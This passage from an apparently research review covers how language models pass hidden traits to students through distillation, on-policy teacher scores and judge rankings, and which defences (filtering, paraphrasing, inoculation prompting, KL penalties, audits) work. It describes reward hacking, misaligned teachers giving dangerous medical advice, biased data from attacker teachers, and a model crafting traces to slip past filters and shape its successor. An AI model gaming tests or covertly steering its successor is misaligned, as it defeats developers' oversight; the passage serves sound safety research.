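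To explain the training effect, the researchers looked for neurons involved in refusal. They added a sentence stating a criminal purpose to each harmful request, which makes refusal more likely, and selected the neurons whose activity rose most. Zeroing these neurons raised the misalignment rate by 13.3 points on average and cut math accuracy by 18.2 points. Zeroing the same number of random neurons lowered misalignment by 2.2 points and math accuracy by 7.3. The neurons that support refusal therefore also support math, and training for one could disturb the other.

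They measure this disturbance with a score called the reciprocal activation shift:

$$\text{RAS} = \frac{2\,\delta_{\text{safe}}\,\delta_{\text{math}}}{\delta_{\text{safe}} + \delta_{\text{math}}}$$

Here $\delta_{\text{safe}}$ is how much the neurons' activity on harmful requests has shrunk, and $\delta_{\text{math}}$ is how much their activity on mathematics has grown. The score is high only if both changes are large. Changes of 0.2 and 0.6 give a score of 0.3, while changes of 0 and 0.8 give 0, even though both pairs average 0.4.

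During GSM8K training, the score correlated with the misalignment rate at 0.89 in Qwen3-4B, 0.71 in OLMo2-1B and Mistral-7B, and 0.30 in Phi3.5-Mini. For random neurons, the average correlation was 0.06. These correlations are based on a handful of saved checkpoints (eight for Qwen3-4B), and OLMo2-1B's misalignment rate had hardly changed by the end of training. The zeroing experiment is stronger evidence that the two abilities share neurons, but it doesn't show that mathematics training weakens refusals by changing those neurons.

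If this account is right, the student loses some caution because learning mathematics alters neurons that refusal depends on, not because a trait passes from the teacher. Correct solutions from a very cautious author could then do the same damage.

### Models distilled from an ordinary teacher

In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared each of several already released reasoning models with an instruction-tuned model of the same size. They grouped the reasoning models by training route: SFT on reasoning traces, reinforcement learning, and distillation. DeepSeek trained the four small models in the distillation group using SFT on R1's output, so they differ from the SFT group more in their data and starting models than in training method.

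On prompts that did nothing to encourage prejudice, the distilled models gave stereotyped replies 10.50 per cent of the time, compared with 4.91 per cent for the instruction-tuned models. Average toxicity, which an automatic classifier scored from 0 to 100, rose only from 17.7 to 20.3. The SFT group reached 41.9 and the reinforcement learning group 31.4. The results for individual distilled models look very different from these averages:

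| Distilled model | Stereotyping, comparison model | Stereotyping, distilled | Toxicity, comparison model | Toxicity, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 16% | 39% | 11.9 | 23.3 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 2% | 2% | 32.6 | 15.7 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0% | 1% | 8.1 | 19.7 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 0% | 0% | 27.4 | 22.4 |

The smallest model accounts for almost all of the rise in stereotyping. Average toxicity stayed steady only because large changes in opposite directions cancelled out. A developer who relied on the averages would worry about stereotyping in the larger models, where it hardly changed, and miss that the Llama model's toxicity more than doubled.

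Distillation also made some behaviour safer. In the privacy test, the prompt contained personal details for five people, such as email addresses, followed by a request for one of them. Models leaked the details in 81.5 per cent of cases after distillation, down from 86.3. With three examples of refusing such requests in the prompt, leaks fell from 22.4 to 5.1 per cent after distillation, and with three examples of complying, they fell from 96.5 to 49.7. The distilled models also declined to judge 32 per cent of harmless moral questions, which the instruction-tuned models almost always answered. But on a set of openly harmful requests, the share of safe responses fell from 80 to 20 per cent.

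### Inherited or lost?

Kini and colleagues suggest that a teacher can pass on its biases and that training for reasoning does nothing to preserve earlier safety behaviour. Neither explanation alone fits their results neatly. If the models had simply lost their safety training, they should not have become better at protecting private details.

Inheritance from R1 fits the toxicity scores better. The comparison models ranged from 8.1 to 32.6, but the distilled models all fell between 15.7 and 23.3, as might happen if they had all moved towards R1's level. The range also narrowed on prompts that demanded toxic language, from 8.1–57.7 to 36.4–50.1. However, losing different amounts of safety training could also leave models more alike, and stereotyping scores did not converge. Kini and colleagues did not test R1 itself, so nobody can tell from these figures whether the distilled models moved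 towards it.

Another problem is that Kini and colleagues compared DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is not the model it was trained from. The distilled model began as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a different model in the same family, according to *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025; not the Liu who led the trait-drift study). It never had the Instruct model's safety training, so it can't have lost it, and some of the difference between the two models may predate the distillation.

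A better experiment would keep the starting model and the problems fixed and change only which model writes the solutions. Suppose two ordinary teacher models differ in how often they stereotype people. Each writes correct solutions of similar length to the same problems, and each set trains a fresh copy of one safety-trained model. Both students should change by about the same amount if they stereotype more because they have lost safety training, but each should move towards its own teacher if they inherit the tendency. The experiment could then repeat the training on a base model, which has no safety training to lose. Solutions written by the starting model would make a weaker control, because training on familiar text changes a model less.

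Tang and Yen's study comes closest to this experiment because it includes two unaltered teachers. Training on the Qwen teacher's solutions made all three students more cautious, while training on the Mistral teacher's made two of the three less cautious. Eroded safety training can't easily explain why some students became more cautious, or why the direction of the change depended on the teacher. An ordinary teacher's solutions evidently do affect a student's caution in a way specific to those solutions. This effect would count as an inherited disposition only if the Qwen teacher was more cautious than the Mistral teacher.

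### What students keep of a teacher's manner

Evidence that students take on a teacher's style is more direct. Liu and colleagues had distilled models answer new examination questions in mathematics and science, then split the answers into sentences. They fed each sentence, with everything before it, to the teacher, the student as it was before distillation, and the distilled model. For a sentence of $n$ tokens, each model's score is the geometric mean of the probabilities $p_k$ it gives to the tokens:

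$$p = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log p_k\Big)$$

Suppose a three-token sentence gets probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 from the teacher and 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 from the original student. The scores are 0.71 and 0.39. The gap exceeds the threshold, which the researchers set between 0.1 and 0.2, so this is a "teacher sentence". A "student sentence" has a similar gap in the other direction. If all three models give nearly the same score, the sentence is "shared". If the teacher and original student roughly agree but the distilled model's score differs, and is usually higher, the sentence is "boosted".

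On average, teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70 per cent of the text. Teacher sentences were more common in correct answers and especially common near the start, where the models analysed the question and planned their approach. In DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model, they predominated after about 4,000 tokens, roughly the most text its starting model could handle. When the researchers substituted a model that had not been the teacher, teacher sentences became the rarest kind, so the method detects something about the true teacher.

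The boosted sentences show a third possibility, that distillation can strengthen a habit the student already had, even if the habit is no more typical of the teacher than of the student. In the two DeepSeek models, boosted sentences often involved checking earlier steps or changing approach, and they were more common in wrong answers than in right ones. The smallest distilled model's stereotyping could be such a habit, since its comparison model already stereotyped more than any of the others.

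Researchers could test this by applying the method to the stereotyped replies. If R1 gave those sentences a much higher probability than the starting model did, inheritance would be the more likely explanation. Even so, a model that has never written long traces may give low probabilities to harmless phrases typical of them, so a "teacher" label on a sentence may reflect only an unfamiliar style.

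Students may also learn which parts of a trace to rely on. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) studied "thought anchors", sentences that influence the rest of the reasoning unusually strongly. Many of these are plans or doubts, such as a remark that the last step was a mistake. To find them, the researchers identified attention heads that repeatedly attend to a few earlier sentences, then ranked sentences by how much attention those heads gave them.

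The teacher was DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model, and the student was Llama-3.2-3B. Both processed the same 128 traces by the teacher. The correlation between their sentence rankings rose after distillation, from 0.70 to 0.78 on mathematics problems and from 0.67 to 0.71 on general-knowledge questions. The overlap between their five highest-ranked sentences also grew, from roughly two and a half sentences to three on mathematics.

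This inheritance crossed between model families, but it was small, and most of the agreement existed before the student saw any of the teacher's work. Hartman and colleagues tested only this pair and did not train a comparison student on another model's traces, so practice at reading long solutions by any author might have raised the agreement just as much. Agreement about which sentences matter also differs from a shared attitude to harm, although a student that attends more to a teacher's plans and doubts may be more likely to pick up the teacher's way of making decisions.

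### Traces that supply an innocent reason

In one experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, reasoning reduced the harm done by training data. The researchers gave Qwen3-32B a system prompt telling it to answer trivia questions wrong on purpose, as if playing a game, and to answer everything else truthfully. They then trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on 6,000 of Qwen's wrong answers under the same prompt. With the prompt still in place, they asked DeepSeek general questions unrelated to trivia.

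When Qwen had written the training answers without reasoning, 18.4 per cent of the student's replies to these questions were misaligned. The figure was 6.3 per cent when Qwen had reasoned first but the researchers removed its traces from the data, and 3.1 per cent when they left the traces in. With other system prompts, both students trained on Qwen's reasoned answers gave misaligned replies about as rarely as the untrained model did.

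Dubiński and colleagues think the traces help by giving an innocent reason for the wrong answers. A trace might say that the user wants a wrong answer as part of a game, so the student would be less likely to learn that it is the kind of model that deceives people. The reverse happened in the experiment with honest code, where traces that discussed cheating taught a student to cheat. In both cases, the reasons in the trace seem to affect what the student learns from the answer.

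However, most of the improvement, the drop from 18.4 to 6.3 per cent, occurred with the traces removed. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the empty thinking tags left in the data may have contributed. Answers written after reasoning may also differ from answers written without it. The further drop to 3.1 per cent could also be due to the test format. The researchers switched thinking off for the test, so a student trained with full traces was answering in a format it had not practised, and misalignment of this kind tends to appear when the test resembles the training. Testing the same student with thinking switched on would show whether the traces had made it safer or had only tied the bad behaviour to a different format. The benefit was also weaker when Qwen3-32B was the student.

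## Training signals without teacher-written text

In most of the experiments so far, the student trained on text that a teacher model had written, so that text was the obvious place to look for the trait. But in on-policy distillation and reinforcement learning, the student writes its own text and the teacher only scores it. If traits still transfer, it must be through something other than the teacher's text.

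### A teacher that only scores

Askin and colleagues compared three ways of learning from the same misaligned teacher. They made twelve teachers from each base model. Each teacher learned to behave badly on one kind of task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarising) in one subject (medicine, finance or sport). The students started from the original, well-behaved model and trained on 240 harmless prompts covering 29 subjects, from cooking to mental health.

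For SFT and full-probability distillation, the teacher wrote the answers, and a judge model removed any that looked even mildly misaligned. For on-policy distillation, the student wrote the answers and the teacher only scored the tokens it had chosen. The table gives the share of misaligned answers, averaged over the teachers and over all twelve combinations of task and subject:

| Model | Teacher | SFT | On-policy | Full probabilities |
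|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 49.8% | 27.1% | 38.9% | 39.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.1% | 29.8% | 41.2% | 39.9% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 46.5% | 26.3% | 36.5% | 36.0% |

On-policy distillation produced 10 to 12 points more misalignment than SFT, and about as much as full-probability distillation. The researchers used the same prompts and number of training steps for all three methods. They reported each method's best run from a range of learning rates, which could exaggerate the effect, but the results changed little across a thirtyfold range of learning rates.

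A three-token example shows how scores can convey a preference. Suppose that the teacher tends to skip checks, and that the student has just finished a calculation and writes "Let me check". Each token's score is the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's:

| Token the student wrote | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let | 50% | 50% | 0 |
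| me | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| check | 40% | 20% | −0.69 |

The negative score makes "check" less likely next time. In another attempt, the student writes "Let me answer". It gives "answer" a probability of 10 per cent and the teacher gives it 30 per cent, so that token scores +1.10 and becomes more likely. The student would look careful to anyone reading the first attempt, but training on that attempt teaches it to check less.

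The one-step theorem extends to this case. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the log-probability of the student's token $y_t$, and let the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small shift $d$. The token's score is then approximately $r_t \approx d^\top g_t$, and the student's average step is $s = \eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t r_t g_t\big]$. The inner product of this step with the teacher's shift is

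$$d^\top s = \eta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\,(d^\top g_t)\Big] \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t^2\Big] \ge 0$$

On average, the student moves towards the teacher whenever their predictions differ on text the student writes, whatever its subject. The theorem's other conditions, such as shared starting weights, must still hold.

Scores can also pass on unintended side effects. Tang and colleagues used on-policy distillation to pass a preference for lions to student models from two Pythia-160M teachers made in different ways. One teacher had trained on 50 statements of the preference, and its students also ended their texts earlier than control students did.

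Askin and colleagues found that misalignment hardly changed when a judge model removed misaligned answers before each update, which discarded 15 to 20 per cent of the student's samples. They were testing a simpler explanation for their results, that the student occasionally writes a bad answer and the teacher's high score makes such answers more common. Misalignment was 39.6 per cent with the filter and 39.3 without it in Llama, 37.6 and 36.8 in Qwen, and 33.8 and 34.4 in OLMo.

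The filter probably failed because it checked only the student's answers, not the teacher's scores. If the student advises someone to see a doctor before stopping a medicine, the answer passes the filter. But a teacher trained to give dangerous medical advice will give those words low probabilities, so the student learns to give this safe advice less often. In such cases the signal isn't really hidden, because an auditor could see from the scores which advice the teacher gave low probabilities.

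### One teacher, different texts

To separate the effect of the text from the effect of the teacher, Askin and colleagues had one misaligned model write the answers and another supply the probabilities. These are the rates of misaligned answers for Qwen3-14B students in four of the tests:

| Teacher's bad task | Writer's bad task | Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | Medical advice | Finance tutoring |
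|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | Medical tutoring | 65.2% | 25.8% | 74.8% | 45.2% |
| Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | 61.5% | 26.5% | 76.0% | 42.8% |
| Sports summaries | Medical tutoring | 5.0% | 19.5% | 20.8% | 5.8% |
| Sports summaries | Sports summaries | 8.5% | 24.5% | 22.2% | 10.5% |

Changing the teacher changed the whole pattern, but changing the writer made little difference. The teacher therefore determines where the misalignment appears, and the text mainly affects where training compares the two models.

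The researchers also tested the opposite direction. They took students that already gave harmful advice and trained them on 800 of the harmful answers that had made them misaligned, but with probabilities from a well-behaved teacher. Misalignment fell from 75.3 to 3.3 per cent in Llama and from 70.1 to 0.4 per cent in Qwen, even though the training text was openly unsafe.

The choice of text still affects how much misalignment passes. When Askin and colleagues replaced the broad prompts with 7,500 problems from MATH, a dataset of mathematics questions, the Llama students had more than six times as many examples but picked up much less misalignment. The untrained model gave misaligned answers 6.7 per cent of the time in these tests and the teachers 83.3 per cent:

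| Training method | Broad prompts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Full probabilities | 71.5% | 31.8% |

On mathematics, on-policy distillation had no stronger effect than SFT. Askin and colleagues suggest that mathematical answers leave little room for misaligned behaviour, so the misaligned teacher and the student would differ on fewer tokens.

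These figures are lower, but they are better evidence for a hidden channel because a solution to an algebra problem contains no medical or financial advice for the teacher to score low. Yan and colleagues found that mathematics training can also weaken a model's refusals, but this is unlikely to explain the on-policy result, because if the teacher had been the unmodified starting model, every score would have been zero and the student wouldn't have changed.

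The teacher's probabilities can make a student more misaligned even when the teacher did not write the mathematics. In a smaller test with 2,000 problems, full-probability distillation on the dataset's own reference answers, which neither model wrote, tripled the student's rate of misalignment to 21.8 per cent. Distillation on the teacher's answers produced a rate of 28.0 per cent.

### Words the student never writes

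On-policy distillation does not pass on every trait of the teacher. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* reports an experiment in which researchers told a teacher model to reason in Spanish and used it to train students that normally reasoned in English. With the usual form of on-policy distillation, the students mostly kept reasoning in English. When the researchers changed either the source of the training text or the way they compared the models' probabilities, the students switched to Spanish almost completely.

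The usual form of comparison weights each possible token by the student's probability. A student reasoning in English gives Spanish words almost no probability, so they barely affect the comparison. The researchers also suggest that the teacher continues in English once it has read English text, despite its instruction. The other form weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it can train the student to use words it would never have chosen.

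This limit offers little protection against a disposition that can be expressed in words the student already uses. A model that recommends seeing a doctor can also recommend stopping the medicine, and training only has to make the second recommendation more likely than the first. Behaviour that depends on an unusual sequence of steps, such as an exploit the student has never tried, may be harder to pass on this way. The Spanish experiment used reasoning tasks, but the students had at most 1.5 billion parameters and most of the solutions were short.

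### One score for a whole attempt

An on-policy teacher scores every token the student generates. Many developers instead use a language model as a judge, which rates a whole attempt or chooses the better of two. The judge's feedback gives the student much less information than token-by-token scores.

In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge's choices alone could carry a preference. A neutral Qwen2.5-7B student wrote five number lists for each prompt. A second copy of the model, instructed to love an animal, served as the judge. The researchers scored each list by how much more likely it was under that instruction than under a neutral one, then labelled the highest-scoring list as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected. They trained one student on these pairs with DPO and another on the same pairs with the labels swapped.

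The normally trained student gave lions a higher probability than the swapped student did on 96 per cent of test questions. The figure was 82 per cent for cats and 52 per cent for pandas; chance would give 50 per cent. Magistrali and colleagues describe the channel as one bit per comparison, but choosing a best and a worst list out of five can convey up to 4.3 bits.

The result depended on access to the judge's probabilities, an important limit because ordinary judges state a verdict. When the researchers instead asked the instructed judge to name the list that better reflected its inner preferences, the figures were 12 per cent for lions, 34 per cent for pandas and zero for cats, the reverse of what transfer would produce. A judge that had acquired its preference through training did better for lions and pandas, but not for cats.

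In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used GRPO to train two student models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, on a judge's scores. Each judge was the student's own starting model, given a preference for one animal through an instruction or fine-tuning. For each prompt, the student wrote eight lists of invented words or of numbers. The reward for each list was the log-probability the judge assigned to it, so the student received one number per list and never saw anything the judge wrote.

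Most of that reward has nothing to do with animals, so Kim and Choi trained students in pairs. For example, one student's judge preferred otters and its twin's preferred beavers. They measured $S$, half the difference between the two students' shifts towards "otter" over "beaver". They repeated this for 48 combinations of student, type of judge, kind of list and pair of animals, and excluded two because the student broke the format rules too often.

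Transfer was significant in 17 of the remaining 46 combinations after correction for multiple tests, and an eighteenth narrowly missed the threshold. All 18 moved in the judge's direction, and six of them used lists of numbers. The effect is small, with a typical $S$ of 0.035 changing the odds between the two names by a factor of $e^{0.07}$, or about 1.07. If one student chose evenly between the two animals, its twin would choose the favoured one about 52 per cent of the time.

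### From the judge's scores to an answer

Kim and Choi divide the process into four stages, each of which can fail. In the first, emission, the judge's preference has to affect its scores. Judges gave higher scores to invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, and to numbers of a certain size. Telling a judge to hate the animal left much of the number bias in place, so the animal's name matters more than the attitude toward it. Instructions to love the animal produced transfer in five of six combinations, instructions to hate it in three, and neutral mentions in two.

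The second stage, absorption, requires the favoured lists to be ones that move the student towards the animal. For the first training step,

$$\Delta S \approx \eta \sum_c d(c)\,k(c)$$

where $d(c)$ is half the difference between the two judges' standardised scores for list $c$, and $k(c)$ is how much more likely that list becomes as the student's preference shifts towards the first animal. Suppose $d$ is 0.05 for a list of large numbers and −0.05 for a list of small ones. If the corresponding values of $k$ are 2 and −2, the sum is 0.2 and the student moves towards the first animal. If they are −2 and 2, the same scores push it the other way.

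In the third stage, transfer, these pushes accumulate over 80 training steps. The student's lists change as it learns, so pushes that begin in the right direction can later reverse. In the last stage, behaviour, the shift has to change the answers the student gives. Kim and Choi sampled answers in twelve combinations, and the choice of animal changed in only two of them, by less than one percentage point. Neither change was significant after correction.

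As a control, they split each reward into the part the two judges shared and the part on which they differed. Removing the second part eliminated transfer in both combinations they tested, although the students still changed as much overall. This confirms that the difference between the judges produced the effect, but the result was nearly inevitable, because $S$ compares two students that now received identical rewards. A more informative test replaced the eight scores with their ranks. Transfer still occurred, so the judge's ranking of the attempts was enough to produce it.

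No test met the criterion for transfer when the judge was a different model from the student. This was true of every combination with judges from the other family and of all 16 tests with 8-billion-parameter judges, including those from the student's own family. These judges' preferences still affected their scores, but the judges favoured different lists. Many of these tests had fewer repetitions than the successful ones, so a weak effect could have gone undetected. Still, when Kim and Choi pooled the results, transfer was clearly stronger with the student's own model as judge than with a judge from the other family.

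The researchers then tried judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers. Of twelve combinations, six showed a significant shift at the end of training, but two of these moved away from the direction the judge favored. The strongest case was a Qwen student that became more likely to describe itself as harsh after its judge had scored only invented words. The choices implied by the students' probabilities shifted by about one percentage point at most. These tests measured how the students described themselves, which is weak evidence that they would treat users harshly.

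### Checking the models that give the scores

Reading the traces is not enough when a misaligned model supplies the scores. A developer could approve every trace the student wrote and still train the student towards the teacher's habits, as happened in the filtered on-policy experiment. The developer also has to test the teacher or judge. Kim and Choi's first two stages can help, because a developer can measure them on the student's own samples before training begins.

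The risk is greatest for on-policy distillation, which had large measured effects and which developers already rely on. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialists, including teachers for safety and human preference, into one student. The student was trained only to match its teachers, so no separate reward would have counteracted an unwanted disposition in one of them. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists other models that learned from specialist teachers, including MiMo-V2-Flash, Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2.

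Hidden transfer is strongest between models with shared weights, and a developer that merges its own specialists may well meet that condition. DeepSeek trained the specialists for *DeepSeek-V4* from its own base model. If the student also started from that base, it would be more exposed to hidden signals than one learning from another company's traces.

Neither of the two main studies tested long reasoning traces. Askin and colleagues used LoRA on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and limited most training answers to 256 tokens, or 1,024 for mathematics. Kim and Choi's students had fewer than two billion parameters, and the researchers switched off Qwen's reasoning. An on-policy teacher can score thousands of tokens in a long trace, but on mathematics the teacher and student may agree on most of them. In GRPO, a judge shown only the final answer still affects the trace, because its score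 applies to every token of the attempt.

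## Can filtering, rewriting or later training remove an inherited trait?

A developer who suspects that a teacher's traces carry an unwanted trait can filter the traces, have another model rewrite them, change how the student trains, or test and correct the finished student. Each remedy relies on an assumption about where the trait lies.

### Filtering

Suppose a developer has 10,000 traces, of which 1,000 contain reward hacks. A filter catches 90 per cent of the hacks and wrongly removes 2 per cent of the other traces. It deletes 900 traces with hacks and 180 other traces, which leaves 8,920 traces, 100 of them with hacks. The share with hacks falls from 10 to 1.1 per cent. A filter that caught 99 per cent would reduce it to 0.1 per cent.

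These percentages measure the remaining risk only if the disposition is confined to the traces that contain hacks. If the teacher's habit of gaming tests slightly changes its word choice everywhere, all 8,920 traces carry it and the better filter has almost no advantage. If the filter checks only the code, habits that a reader could spot in the reasoning also get through. At the rate found in GPT-4o-mini's honest examples, about 2,800 of the 8,820 honest traces would state an intention to pass the tests. The misalignment also persisted when Anthropic trained only on episodes without hacks.

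Draganov and colleagues found that filtering prose can fail even when the developer knows what the trait is. Tamas Madl notes in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* that the trait in their experiments still transferred despite eleven defences, including paraphrasing all of the text.

The bias in such data can be traced, though. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) used a standard model to turn a data set's answers into vectors that represent their meaning. They subtracted the vectors of clean answers and compared the result with a long list of possible topics. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, the method scored 0.83 at identifying the topic of the bias when they knew which teacher model the attacker had used, and 0.46 when they didn't. The drop may be because different teachers seem to express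 the same bias in different words.

However, the method needs clean answers for comparison. It also relies on finding a topic, which is obvious for a love of one country but may not be for a tendency to skip checks.

A teacher might also try to get past the filter. According to *Generalisation Hacking*, a model prompted to influence its successor produced traces that passed filters and had some of the intended effect.

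### Rewriting

If a trait lies in the teacher's wording, a paraphrase might remove it. The result should depend on which model paraphrases the text, because each model has its own habits. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, by Gisler and colleagues, shows how much a biased rewriter can add to previously clean text.

The researchers used Claude to write 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, such as one about how microscopes work. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love an animal and then had it paraphrase the sentences faithfully. A judge model scored each paraphrase from 0 to 1 on how well it kept the meaning, and the researchers discarded those scoring 0.95 or lower, along with any that contained words connected with the animal. They trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. A control student trained on paraphrases that GPT-4.1 nano wrote without being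 told to love an animal.

For dolphins and eagles, they also wrote 1,000 sentences that insulted the animal, and had a teacher that loved it paraphrase them. The table gives the difference between the two students in how often they named the animal as their favourite, in percentage points:

| Animal | Unrelated sentences | Insulting sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 | +18.1 |
| Eagle | +11.1 | +12.8 |
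| Owl | +3.6 (not significant) | not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 | not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 | not tested |

The control student trained on neutral paraphrases of the insults named dolphins in 34.4 per cent of answers, close to the untrained model's 31.8 per cent, so frequent mentions of dolphins don't explain the result. Softened insults don't seem to explain it either. A second judge checked samples of the accepted paraphrases, and the researchers found only seven softened or reversed insults for dolphins and two for eagles. However, no human systematically checked the paraphrases' meaning, and only two of the five animals showed a strong effect.

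The insults are a weaker test than they appear because they did not make the control student like dolphins or eagles any less. Text that did lower a student's opinion of the animals might still block the trait.

Blank and colleagues repeated the basic experiment with Llama-3.1-8B. A preference for tigers passed through paraphrases of everyday instructions and answers, and a single steering vector accounted for it, as with number lists.

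A developer who wants to clean a teacher's traces would choose a rewriter without the trait. Tang and Yen came closer to this with their worked solutions, and the difference in caution survived rewriting by untouched models. In theory, the best rewriter is the student's own starting model, because its word choices follow the student's own probabilities except where it keeps something from the original. But a faithful paraphrase keeps a great deal, including the order of the steps and the alternatives the teacher considered. Having the clean model solve each problem from scratch would remove all of this, but it would also remove the reasoning the developer wanted from the teacher.

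### Naming the trait during training

Inoculation prompting adds a request for the unwanted trait to the training prompt and leaves the training responses unchanged. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) rewrote solutions to school mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 learned both habits when trained on these solutions. When the training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish" and the test prompt did not, the model replied in English but still often used capitals.

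Their explanation is that training changes a model only as far as the model fails to predict the data. An instruction to speak Spanish already makes Spanish responses likely, so training on them does little to make the model speak Spanish in general.

The researchers also tested this method on hidden transfer. GPT-4.1, instructed to love owls, wrote about 30,000 lists of numbers. A student model trained on these lists named owls in 25 per cent of answers, against about 10 per cent for the untrained model. When the researchers restored the owl instruction during training, the increase disappeared.

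When the teacher is the student's starting model with an instruction added, restoring that instruction during training has the model train on its own output under the prompt that produced it. Recontextualised training instead changes the prompt between generation and training. With the instruction restored, the training updates towards different answers cancel out on average at the start, as they do in standard training without a filter.

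The method requires knowing the trait in order to write the prompt, and a prompt about something closely related may not work. Prompts that mentioned owls worked, even one that told the model to hate them, but one that told it to love birds did not. Tan and colleagues suggest that the student had mainly learned to give the word "owl" more weight. The prompt also recreates the teacher's exact situation only if the teacher's trait came from an instruction. If the trait came from training, a prompt describing it can at best approximate that situation.

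A general description in the prompt can be enough to reduce some harmful traits. The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the broad misalignment caused by three different data sets, one of which contained only odd tastes in art and music. A prompt that mentioned "an unusual token" also protected against a backdoor without naming the trigger. But these prompts still described the problem, and a similar prompt that did not describe it had no effect.

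A prompt may also still bring out the trait. Models inoculated while they learned to write insecure code still gave some misaligned answers when the test prompt said "You write secure code". The experiments cover only supervised fine-tuning.

### Limiting how far the student moves

The penalty with which Liu and colleagues reduced misaligned answers also depends on a known trait. The researchers first find a set of test answers whose probabilities change when a model receives the biased instruction. They combine these changes into one number, $\delta$, which measures how far the student has moved towards the trait, and train with the loss

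$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\Big[\max(0,\, \delta - \tau_{\text{high}})^2 + \max(0,\, \tau_{\text{low}} - \delta)^2\Big]$$

Training is ordinary SFT while $\delta$ stays between $\tau_{\text{low}}$ and $\tau_{\text{high}}$. Outside that range, the penalty grows quickly. In Qwen, the penalty reduced the preference for whales from 48.1 to 0.3 per cent, with almost no loss of accuracy on the number task. In Llama, it lowered accuracy by about four points in the animal experiments.

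Developers can use an ordinary KL penalty without knowing the trait. But when it reduced misalignment as much in Qwen, it lowered accuracy by about 12 points, because it also restricts the learning developers want.

Yanagisawa and colleagues got a better result with "liminal training", which Liu and colleagues describe as a KL penalty whose strength changes during training. It suppressed animal preferences in students trained on GSM8K traces while preserving much of the improvement in mathematics. In another test, a student learned from French reasoning traces but still answered in English when asked in English. Learning a very different way of reasoning would require a student to move further from its starting point, and it is unclear whether the penalty could then separate the trait from the skill.

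### Finding a trait nobody has named

Egan and colleagues designed their method, STIFLE, for developers who don't know what the trait is. It assumes that a trait affects everything the teacher writes in much the same way, while different tasks teach the student different skills.

The developer collects several data sets from one teacher and fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model on each. Subtracting the base model's weights from each result gives the weight updates $\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_m$. Their average is $\bar\Delta$, and the matrix $S$ records how they vary around it:

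$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} (\Delta_j - \bar\Delta)(\Delta_j - \bar\Delta)^\top, \qquad \hat u = \frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar\Delta \rVert}$$

Applying $S^{-1}$ shrinks the parts of the average that vary most between data sets. The result is $\hat u$, the estimated direction of the trait.

Suppose an update has two parts, a trait and a skill, and that four data sets produce the updates (0.9, 2), (1.1, 4), (1.1, 6) and (0.9, 8). The average is (1, 5), which points mostly towards the skill. But the trait part has a variance of 0.01, and the skill part has a variance of 5. The two parts do not vary together, so applying $S^{-1}$ divides each part's average by its variance. This gives (100, 1), which points almost entirely towards the trait.

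The developer can then edit a student whose update is $\Delta$:

$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_{\text{base}} + \Delta - \alpha\,\langle \Delta, \hat u \rangle\, \hat u$$

At $\alpha = 1$, this removes the part of the update that lies along $\hat u$. Larger values reverse that part, which exaggerates the trait's direction and may reveal what the trait is.

Egan and colleagues tested this on the animal preferences described earlier. They had ten data sets for each animal, including the two sets of reasoning traces, and edited the student trained on each data set with a direction computed from the other nine. Some value of $\alpha$ up to 1 removed the preference without harming performance on the task. When $\alpha$ was between about 5 and 8, the model mentioned the animal even when asked questions such as what the capital of France is. At higher values, it produced nonsense.

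The exaggerated models also named the animal when asked for their least favourite, so this test shows the subject of a trait more clearly than the model's attitude toward that subject. To choose how much to subtract, the developer still has to write a test for the trait and find the smallest $\alpha$ at which the trait no longer appears. A trait that appears only in unusual contexts could survive if the test doesn't include those contexts.

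The evidence is limited to one 7-billion-parameter model, small LoRA adapters and animal preferences. The researchers gave each teacher the same instruction for every task, which helps make the trait as consistent as the method assumes. The method also returns a direction even when the teacher has no unwanted trait.

This could be a problem for reasoning data in particular. If all the data sets consist of long traces, every update teaches the student to write them, and that skill may be as consistent across updates as the trait. Subtracting the direction the updates share could then remove the skill too. Mixing traces with other kinds of output, as Egan and colleagues did, should help, but someone who has downloaded a set of mathematics traces may have nothing else from that teacher.

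### Auditing before and after training

An audit is meant to detect a trait, not necessarily to remove it. Madl argues that no single audit works for every trait, because traits can depend on different parts of a model.

In the digit classifier that learns from random noise, an audit before training works very well. It computes the student's first update $d_0$ and measures how closely it points in the direction of the teacher's own shift $d$:

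$$\text{coverage} = \frac{d_0^\top d}{\lVert d_0 \rVert\, \lVert d \rVert}$$

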